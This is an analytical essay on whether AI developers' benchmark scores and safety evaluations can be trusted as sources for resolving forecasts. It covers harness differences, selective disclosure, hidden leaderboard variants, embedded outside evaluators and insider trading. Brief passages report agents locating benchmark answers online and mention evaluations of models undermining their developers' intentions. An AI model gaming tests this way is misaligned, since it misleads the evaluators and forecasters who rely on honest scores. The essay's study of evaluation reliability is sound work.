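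The connection to the model can matter even more. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on a customer service test between its own interface and the standard one most outsiders would use. Epoch also ran several open models through different hosting companies. Some hosts refused requests when traffic was heavy, or cut answers short. One ignored the setting for how hard the model should think, so low, medium and high all performed the same. These faults were worse for newer models, which outsiders are in a hurry to test.

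Most of these faults lower the score, so if a tester gets 60% where the developer reported 70%, the developer may have exaggerated or the tester may have a bad connection. Epoch's staff report spending a lot of effort trying to replicate known scores through third-party hosts. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the result less independent, because a tester who keeps looking for bugs until their score rises to match the developer's will find agreement more often than they should.

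Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tried to remove some of this variation by building a single system to run agents on many benchmarks. They used it for 21,730 runs of 9 models on 9 benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Before that, testers had used the same harness for four or more of these models on only two of the nine benchmarks. Because developers' claims usually come from other harnesses, the leaderboard is better suited to comparing models than to checking those claims.

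Their experience shows how an outsider can go wrong without noticing. Some harnesses failed silently, which made models look weaker than they were. Some providers replaced a model without announcing it or changing its name, so two testers could request the same name and get different models. General-purpose harnesses did worse than specialised ones in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified and in 9 of 12 on a test of reproducing scientific papers.

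Other errors inflated scores. The official harness for an airline customer service test had real test questions among its worked examples, and Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs. They also read transcripts and found eight cases where agents had located the benchmark's answers online.

Most outsiders can't afford to reproduce developers' headline scores, which come from running the most expensive models at the highest settings. Kapoor and colleagues left out a run of Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark because it would have cost an estimated $20,000, half as much as the rest of their evaluation.

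### What a checkable report would contain

In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin and colleagues proposed a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests. Under the standard, a developer reports the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of questions, the scoring method, the number of runs and the elicitation methods. It also provides an example question and says in advance which results would change its conclusion. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

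Reed and colleagues, who also worked on the standard, applied it to three reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports date from spring 2025, before the standard existed. Between them, they at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met eight. None included an example question, full details of elicitation, or the evidence that would have led to a different conclusion. On its best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind.

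The researchers had picked these three reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so a wider sample would probably have done worse. But three is a small sample, and their overall impression was that reporting was improving.

One of their examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1, using a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A forecaster who read only OpenAI's card would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this skill.

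Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, and the results showed a modest improvement over the previous Gemini. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources and found that the model outperformed experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, since a full account of a weapons test could help an attacker. Reed and colleagues suggest that the developer then show everything to an independent party, which publicly confirms that the testing followed good practice. Standards for outside evaluators are at an early stage. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions one called AEF-1, which covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency.

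### Evaluators inside the companies

A records check depends on the developer's permission. METR could calculate that Anthropic's research had sped up by a factor of 1.97 only because Anthropic had shared an unredacted report. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to go further and let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

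Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. Six METR employees have desks, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They can't see customer data, privileged legal correspondence or, in most cases, details of the models' architecture. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories that it fixed in advance. METR may say publicly if it thinks a redaction is excessive.

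UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. METR was the only organisation at the top level when the report appeared. For a forecaster waiting for bad news, silence from an evaluator that needs permission could mean either that it found nothing or that Anthropic refused to let it publish.

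Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and would pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

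OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators can get access to checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and staff, depending on what each assessment needs. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

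Under Apollo's agreement, for example, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but can't ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

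These evaluators mainly examine whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work. Apollo, for example, will assess whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their developers' intentions. Their findings could affect questions about incidents or safety determinations, but the plan doesn't include rerunning the benchmarks behind the scores in a launch post. In October, METR reviewed the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings from Anthropic's August risk report. That review is closer to what a resolver needs because it tests a specific published account.

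All of this is voluntary. In the White House accord of September 2026, the companies promised to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that evaluators have no uniform set of rules and much less power than the companies they assess. Researchers also told NPR that people often can't tell much from results about how a model behaves outside the test. Better access doesn't solve that problem, since an evaluator can confirm every number in a report and still not know how the model will behave elsewhere.

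Statutory audits could make some access compulsory, but those in Illinois are not due until 2028. Their value to forecasters will depend on whether auditors examine individual test results or only check that a company followed its own procedures, since a company can follow its procedures and still publish a score that nobody else can reproduce.

### When nobody has reproduced a result

Of the results that Reuel and colleagues collected, 98.2% were each reported by only one party, so the lack of a second measurement is normal and is almost no evidence against a score. It is also little evidence for the score unless outsiders have had a real chance to test it.

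Suppose that 90% of developers' scores are sound, that outsiders are equally likely to test sound and unsound scores, and that a test always exposes an unsound one. (These assumptions are illustrative and generous to the testers.) If outsiders test 2% of scores, a score that no one has contradicted is 90.2% likely to be sound, barely above the initial 90%. If they test 90%, the likelihood rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), or about 99%. A forecaster should therefore ask how many people could have run the test and would have published a contradiction.

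Many people could have reproduced a developer's score on a question-and-answer benchmark if the model has been released. The GPQA comparison suggests that their results will usually be within a few points of the developer's. On agent benchmarks, the choice of harness alone can change a score by 10 to 15 points, so a score that no one has reproduced is a much rougher guide to what others will get. Scores for unreleased models deserve the most caution, particularly if the developer mentions using an unusual amount of compute, as Chen did for o3.

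This discount applies to estimates of what the model can do, and not to forecasts of the score that the developer will publish.

Private tests of dangerous capabilities are the hardest to reproduce. If a developer runs its own questions on a version of its model without safeguards, outsiders cannot refute the result without the developer's cooperation, so the result does not become more credible by going unchallenged, even for years.

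## Incentives that shape what developers publish

A developer chooses which evaluation results to release, and outsiders can check only those. Its reasons for choosing them affect how likely a result is to come out in time to resolve a question, and how likely the question is to resolve YES when the model lacks the capability.

### What developers gain and lose

High scores on general benchmarks attract customers and investors, and disappointing news about a model can cost its developer money. On July 16, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, and Google never released the model. The German article *Alphabet Aktie* (2026) summarises investors' claims that the class A shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 4.4% on July 17.

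High scores on dangerous capabilities can both hurt and help a developer. They can oblige it to pay for tighter security, restrict what customers may do, delay a launch and answer to regulators. But a model that finds software flaws better than any rival also attracts companies that want to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, and announcing a danger makes the developer look both strong and careful. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity but still launched it, with limits on its full abilities.

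Each pressure predicts a different pattern in what developers publish.

| Developer's main aim | Accuracy | Omission | Timing | Choice of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a general model | Scores too high, through generous harnesses and budgets | Weak results go unpublished | Scores appear on launch day | Tests on which the model leads |
| Avoid safeguards and delay | Danger understated, through weak elicitation | High scores go unpublished, especially near a threshold | Safety results appear after launch | Private tests that outsiders can't compare |
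| Advertise strength or caution | Danger overstated, and thresholds declared early | Reassuring results get little space | Warnings accompany a launch | Tests with striking comparisons to human experts |

The last two rows predict opposite errors, so someone who already distrusts a developer can explain away almost any safety result, attributing a low score to weak elicitation or a high one to marketing. To tell the two errors apart, we need evidence the developer didn't select, such as the results of a test it committed to in advance.

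The evidence for the first row is mixed. Developers' scores on the science test GPQA were about one point higher than Epoch AI's on average, a tiny difference in the predicted direction. On SWE-bench Verified, some of the survey's respondents forecast high scores because they expected developers to optimise for the benchmark, and Epoch AI agrees that some people's job is to raise scores on it. The best score still finished 7 points below the median forecast, so knowing that developers have a strong incentive to raise a score isn't enough to predict how far it will rise.

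### Why silence might be informative

Economists have argued that firms will publish even their bad results. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) analysed sellers who know their product's quality and can stay silent about it but can't lie.

Suppose ten developers have scores of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. If readers assume that a silent developer has an average score, 55, then every developer above 55 does better by publishing. The average of the remaining five is 30, so those with 40 and 50 publish too. The average falls to 20, so the developer with 30 publishes, and then to 15, so the developer with 20 publishes. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and readers can therefore infer its score.

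A forecaster could treat a score missing from a system card as a bad score if several premises held, but system cards satisfy them unevenly.

A developer's published evaluation is a reliable resolution source only if the developer can't lie about the result, or is at least likely to be caught. Public benchmarks roughly meet this condition once a model is on sale, since many people can rerun them, but a private test of weapons capabilities on a version without safeguards does not.

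A developer may withhold evaluation results, even if that raises some suspicion, because publishing them carries risks. Details of a biological test could help an attacker, and a result close to a threshold could commit the company to expensive safeguards.

A developer can benefit from omitting a poor result if readers don't notice the omission or don't suspect that the result was poor. In laboratory experiments, Jin, Luca and Martin found that people weren't suspicious enough of undisclosed results (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021), so senders gained by withholding poor ones. Readers can easily make this mistake with a launch table, because it lists only the tests the company chose.

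Assuming the worst about an unpublished result works only if everyone agrees on which results are bad. On a hacking test, a customer who buys security software may fear a low score, while a regulator fears a high one. These two readers would assume opposite things about a missing score, and the developer can't satisfy both by publishing.

The premise that fails most often is that readers know the developer has a result at all. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that a firm can hide bad news if readers think it may simply have none. Let *q* be the probability, in readers' eyes, that the developer ran a test, and suppose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with high scores being good news. The developer publishes any score above some cut-off *t*. At the cut-off it gains nothing either way, so *t* must equal the average score that readers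 attribute to a silent developer:

*t* = [(1 − *q*)/2 + *q* *t*²/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *q* *t*]

The first term in each bracket covers developers that didn't run the test, and the second covers those that ran it and hid the result. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*))

If readers are 50% sure that the developer ran the test, developers hide the worst 41% of results. At 90% they hide the worst 24%, and at 99% they still hide the worst 9%. Silence is only moderately informative in these cases. When readers are 50% sure, a silent developer is hiding a result just 29% of the time.

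A developer can raise *q* by committing to particular tests. OpenAI's framework names three categories of dangerous capability, so readers would notice if a system card left out cybersecurity, but they might not notice if it left out Cybench. OpenAI reported its own hacking tests for o3 but no Cybench score. It may have wanted to avoid comparisons, or it may have preferred tests it built and already knows how to run.

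### Late and missing system cards

Readers have even less information when a developer delays or omits a system card than when it leaves out a single test, and this happened several times in 2025. OpenAI released Deep Research on February 2 and published its card on February 25. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25 and published a model card on April 16. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card and told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9 and published its card on August 20.

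The delay in publishing Deep Research's card could have changed how one of the survey's questions resolved. The question resolved YES because the card reported a Medium grade on cybersecurity. If the deadline had been February 15, it would have resolved NO, even though paying customers were already using the model.

The delays fit the prediction that developers publish unwelcome safety results after launch, and they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that companies race to release models and finish the paperwork afterwards. The Deep Research card contained news that a worried company might want to postpone, but showing that bad news causes delay would require comparing how late alarming and reassuring cards were across many releases.

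How developers labeled their models also gave them room to avoid publishing evaluations. Google called its early release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not the kind of model that needed a system card. If a question uses the words "any frontier model" or "upon release", the resolver has to decide whether to accept such labels.

### The Cybench forecast

The median survey respondent predicted a best Cybench score of 62% by the end of 2025, but the result was 82%. Epoch AI's analysis gives two likely reasons for the underestimate. Many respondents thought developers would be reluctant to report a high score, because it would suggest strong cyberattack abilities and draw scrutiny. Respondents also often argued that the benchmark was hard without extrapolating from past scores.

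The evidence that developers are more open about dangerous capabilities than people fear is weak. Epoch AI's author calls the explanation a guess, based on the few dozen of the 421 respondents who gave reasons. We don't know how many points each respondent subtracted for reluctance, or whether those who gave no reasons subtracted any.

Respondents also started from the wrong figure, 35% instead of 45%, and their median forecast was 27 points above it. If they had added the same 27 points to the correct figure, they would have predicted 72%, which would have halved the error. This is only a rough estimate, because some people forecast by other methods, but it suggests that reluctance accounts for much less of the error.

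The question was about the best score from anyone, so it is a poor test of how often developers withhold results. Suppose five developers each have a model that would score about 80%, and each independently has a 60% chance of keeping the score private. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, so the question would usually resolve at about 80% even if most developers withheld their scores. Anthropic published a score of 82% for Claude Opus 4.5, but that doesn't show whether its rivals withheld theirs.

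A result above the forecast also does not rule out that a company withheld a better one. If another company had privately scored 90%, the survey would have looked the same.

The survey's questions on OpenAI's risk levels don't clearly support the reluctance explanation either. Epoch AI thinks respondents may have overrated OpenAI's incentive to underreport CBRN risk, where they gave a rise only a 30% chance. But it notes that OpenAI had the same incentive for cybersecurity and model autonomy, where the median respondent correctly thought a rise more likely than not.

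A better test would start with a list of evaluations that developers are known to have run, then check how many they published and whether the missing results were the alarming ones. Outside evaluators with access to internal records could make such a list. Forecasting surveys can't provide this test, because a single number combines respondents' errors about the models with their errors about the companies.

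### Selecting from private variants

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes against its rival, ignoring ties. Forecasting questions about which company has the "best" model often use this ranking.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the version they released. The researchers collected random battles from January to March 2025 and identified the hidden models. They counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included its models on a separate leaderboard for images.

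The highest of several private scores is biased upwards, like the top score on any leaderboard. The researchers demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical models' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer exploits ordinary noise when it keeps the higher score.

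A more serious disagreement concerns the size of the bias. In a summary of their findings, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but in the main text they report about 50 points from 20 variants. If variants' scores follow a normal distribution, the first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. The estimated gain therefore depends heavily on how much the variants differ. LMArena said that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

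The published intervals imply that each score in the experiment with identical models had a standard error of about 11 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is typically 2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 models implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible if each model gets several times as many votes. A bias of roughly 10 to 25 points therefore seems reasonable for identical models. This is far less than 100 points, but it could still change a model's rank, since four models fell within a gap of 17 points.

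When the variants differ in quality, part of the gain from choosing the best one is real. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. A forecaster predicting only the published rank doesn't need to separate skill from luck, but someone using the rank to compare two companies' abilities does.

LMArena also argues that the bias fades as users cast new votes after the release. New votes do correct for luck, because a lucky score doesn't repeat, but they don't remove the advantage of training on what Arena's users like. Singh and colleagues found that testing three variants instead of one raised the share of users' prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that this test has only 500 questions and an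 AI judge, so the result may not carry over to people's votes.

Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. LMArena had its own reputation to protect. Both sides agree, though, that developers could test several variants privately. LMArena says any company could do this and its policy had been public since March 2024, while Singh and colleagues say only some companies seemed to know.

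Arena, as the site is now called, still lets developers test several variants of a model privately under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. The developer sees the results privately and may withdraw an unreleased model. If the developer later releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A question that resolves on launch day may therefore use a lucky score that falls a week later. For models that are already public, Arena does not stop a test once it has begun, and it publishes the score whatever the result. These scores are a better basis for comparing companies because the developer cannot choose which ones are published.

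### How much a lead can withstand

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask how many hidden attempts it would take for a leaderboard lead to stop being good evidence that the developer has a better model.

If a developer tests one model that is no better than its rival, a standard statistical test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a lead. With *k* such models that are independent, the chance that at least one appears to lead is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 75% for Meta's 27. Variants of one model share most of their mistakes, so 27 variants are less likely to produce a false lead than 27 independent models. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen examined, the 27 variants were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent attempts, which would put the chance of a false lead at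 very roughly 23% to 62%.

They then examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six fixed tests. In 391 pairs, the gap was too small to support a claim that the higher-ranked model was better, even if its developer had tested no other variants. One of the three remaining gaps would also be too small if the developer had tested as few as three hidden variants. Another was 2.61 standard errors, and whether that was enough depended on how similar the hidden variants were, which nobody outside the company could know.

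Hidden selection therefore mattered for very few of these comparisons, because most of the rankings were already too close to be meaningful. Forecasters can expect questions about first place to depend on small differences, and a developer with many variants has more chances to come out ahead.

### Llama 4's custom entry

In April 2025 Meta also advertised a high Arena rating for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned differently from the one it released. This problem is more basic than selection because the rating was for a different model from the one developers could download.

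LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to change its rules. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

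Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was leaving to start his own company, so he had some reason to be critical, but he was also admitting something embarrassing about his employer.

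Even if each score accurately measured the version that Meta tested, the table could combine the best scores of several versions and so describe a model that didn't exist. Arena now requires a developer that gets an early public rating to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and removes the rating if it doesn't. A question about "Llama 4 Maverick" would need a similar condition to exclude the experimental version.

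### A benchmark the developer paid for

OpenAI had an advantage on FrontierMath because it had commissioned the benchmark and, as AI Digest notes, had most of the answers. Many readers learned of the funding only when OpenAI announced o3's score in December 2024. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

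There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. But access to the problems is useful even to a company that never trains on the answers. Its staff can see which kinds of problem a model gets wrong, try several versions and amounts of computing power, and decide whether the result is worth announcing. A rival without access has to wait for someone else to run the test.

The secrecy also meant that readers could infer little from a missing score. If o3 had scored 5%, OpenAI could have left FrontierMath out of its launch, and nobody outside would have had reason to think it had run the test (in Dye's model, *q* was close to zero). Once the arrangement became public, an OpenAI launch without a FrontierMath score would have been more suspicious.

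Funding benchmarks also gives a developer some influence over which abilities can be measured. A developer can pay for a hard mathematics test because it expects its next model to do well at mathematics. Every score may then be correct even though the available benchmarks, taken together, exaggerate progress. But good benchmarks need funding, and FrontierMath with OpenAI's funding was more informative to forecasters than no FrontierMath. Epoch AI limits the harm by keeping a holdout set and publishing its own runs.

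### What the law changes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the day they deploy a new frontier model, a report summarising their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, and "frontier" means trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer can redact trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why.

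A three-week delay like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro would violate this law if the model met the definition. The duty also raises *q*, since readers know an assessment must exist. They still don't know which tests it contained, because the developer writes the framework and summarises the results.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. This should encourage developers to treat a model as dangerous out of caution, because understating a danger is riskier for them. The law does little to deter inflated coding scores, which normally aren't statements about catastrophic risk.

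Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together earned that much about every 17 minutes at the end of 2025, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably matter more than the fine. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework. The disagreement shows that a developer can reduce its legal risk by writing vaguer commitments, which are also harder to use in a forecasting question.

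By signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models agree to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report before putting a model on the market. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the AI Act, under which fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The code helps regulators more than forecasters because developers have to publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. A regulator might know that a model had reached a threshold months before any public source could resolve a question about it.

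Securities law covers the ordinary scores and launch plans that SB 53 leaves out. In October 2026 an investor sued Alphabet, alleging that chief executive Sundar Pichai had made Gemini 3.5 Pro seem on track despite "disappointing training results" (Varona, 2026, *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag*). By late November no court had ruled and Alphabet hadn't commented publicly. Such suits are common after a share price falls, so this one is weak evidence that Alphabet hid anything.

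In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over pure silence under the main provision against misleading statements. To sue over an omission, they must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. A company that publishes no training results is therefore safer from such suits than one that publishes only the favorable ones. A developer with mixed results may prefer to publish nothing, which weakens the pressure to disclose that Grossman and Milgrom described.

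A company selling shares to the public for the first time faces stricter rules. Investors can sue it over a material error or a missing required fact in its registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. US law protects many companies' forward-looking statements, but not those made in initial public offerings. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include every serious risk, even an uncertain one. This may help explain why Anthropic's declaration about automated AI research first appeared in a share filing in November 2026. A warning in such a filing can also reflect legal caution as well as the company's view of its models.

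### Staff who know the answer early

Dozens of people may know a result before a system card comes out, including the staff who ran the tests and the outside evaluators who received early versions of the model. If a prediction market pays real money on the result, any of them could profit by betting on it.

OpenAI fired an employee over prediction market trading. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told staff that the person had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't name the employee or disclose the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether they concerned an evaluation.

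Wired also reported suspicions of wider insider trading. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) summarises an analysis by the financial data firm Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts on the prediction market Polymarket around events at OpenAI. In one case, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled a web browser. The pattern is suspicious, but the accounts' owners are unknown, and a firm that searches thousands of trades for well-timed ones will find some that were only lucky.

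The best-documented case is that of Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer. On May 27, 2026, US prosecutors unsealed charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against him, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued him the same day. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) calls it the first charge of insider trading on prediction markets against an employee of a public company. Prosecutors allege that he looked up Google's most popular searches of 2025 before the company published its annual list, and made more than $1.2 million by betting on who would be on it. His lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

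The bets described in CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* (2026) had nothing to do with AI capabilities, but the markets worked in the same way as a question about a system card, because Google held the data and settled the bets by publishing the list. According to the article, a Google spokesperson said that the tool the accused employee used was available to all employees. A company that guards its models carefully may take much less care with their evaluation scores.

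Some people defend insider trading on prediction markets because it makes prices more accurate, and Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that the markets themselves have courted insiders for this reason. A forecaster who sees a price jump the day before a launch may learn something, but often only hours before everyone would have known anyway. Outsiders who expect to lose to insiders may also stop trading, which makes prices less accurate for the rest of the year.

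### Staff who can change the answer

An employee who can influence a result can profit by changing it, as well as by trading on inside information. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a developer reports by December 31 that a model has reached a threshold, and an employee buys 20,000 contracts at 10 cents each. If they can raise the probability of a report from 10% to 40%, their expected profit is $20,000 × 0.4 − $2,000, or $6,000. An employee who bet against the report could profit by preventing it.

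Economists distinguish manipulating the outcome from manipulating the price. In a laboratory experiment, Hanson, Oprea and Porter paid some traders to push prices in a particular direction, and found that prices stayed about as accurate because the other traders expected this and bet against them (*Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, 2006). That defence fails when someone manipulates the outcome. A trader who bets against an employee with control over the report loses, because the report comes out as the employee wanted.

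*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models markets inside companies, where employees trade on results they can affect. *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) shows that some schemes can reward accurate forecasts without rewarding harmful actions, but that in the worst case their cost grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

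Scoring rules such as the Brier score still reward employees for making their own forecasts come true. The Brier penalty for a forecast of *p* is 2*p* − 1 larger after a NO than after a YES, so an employee who has entered 90% gains 0.8 points by turning a NO into a YES. Metaculus offers mostly reputation and occasional prizes, so few employees would risk their jobs for a better score there. Real-money markets are more tempting, but many questions about system cards attract so little money that a large bet would move the price before the employee could buy much.

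Companies have much more at stake in these announcements than they could win by betting on them. OpenAI wouldn't declare a model Critical to win a few thousand dollars, so the main risk is from individual staff. Most of them couldn't change a determination that senior executives have to approve, but changing its date is easier. Someone who asks for another week of testing in late December, or who holds up a system card for a final review, can make a question resolve NO instead of YES without falsifying anything, and the delay would look like ordinary caution.

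## When outside evaluators disagree with the developer

A company's staff can delay its own system card but usually not an outside evaluator's report. If the developer and the evaluator give different answers, a question that names one of them still has a clear source. If the question names neither, the resolver has to choose between them, which requires understanding what they disagree about.

### Four kinds of disagreement

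An outside evaluator and a developer can disagree in at least four ways:

- They run the same test under the same conditions and get different numbers.
- They run the test under different conditions, as Epoch AI and OpenAI did with o3 on FrontierMath.
- They score the same runs by different rules.
- They accept the same evidence but judge it differently against a capability threshold.

A disagreement suggests that someone made an error only if the two sides report different numbers under the same conditions and the gap is too large to be chance. Otherwise, both sides can be right, so a resolver may not find an error on either side.

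### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which built it, scores a model by comparing the number of actions it needs with the number people need, so a score of 90% doesn't mean the model finished 90% of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

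| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning effort setting hardly affects Astra's score with the adapter but matters a great deal in the Standard harness. More effort doesn't always help there, since Astra did better with reasoning off than on low. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at full effort. Extra spending doesn't explain the gap, because the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

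OpenAI had made the case for these settings five weeks before it launched Astra, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company says it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship, scored only 7.8%. It found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out each game afresh on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it needed about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI stood to benefit from this finding, but ARC Prize later saw a large gain from the same kind of change when it tested Astra.

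Neither side disputes the other's number, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes both. They disagree about what the numbers are for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates" the test, meaning that its score has almost no room left to improve. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through one minimal interface, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with tools its developer designed.

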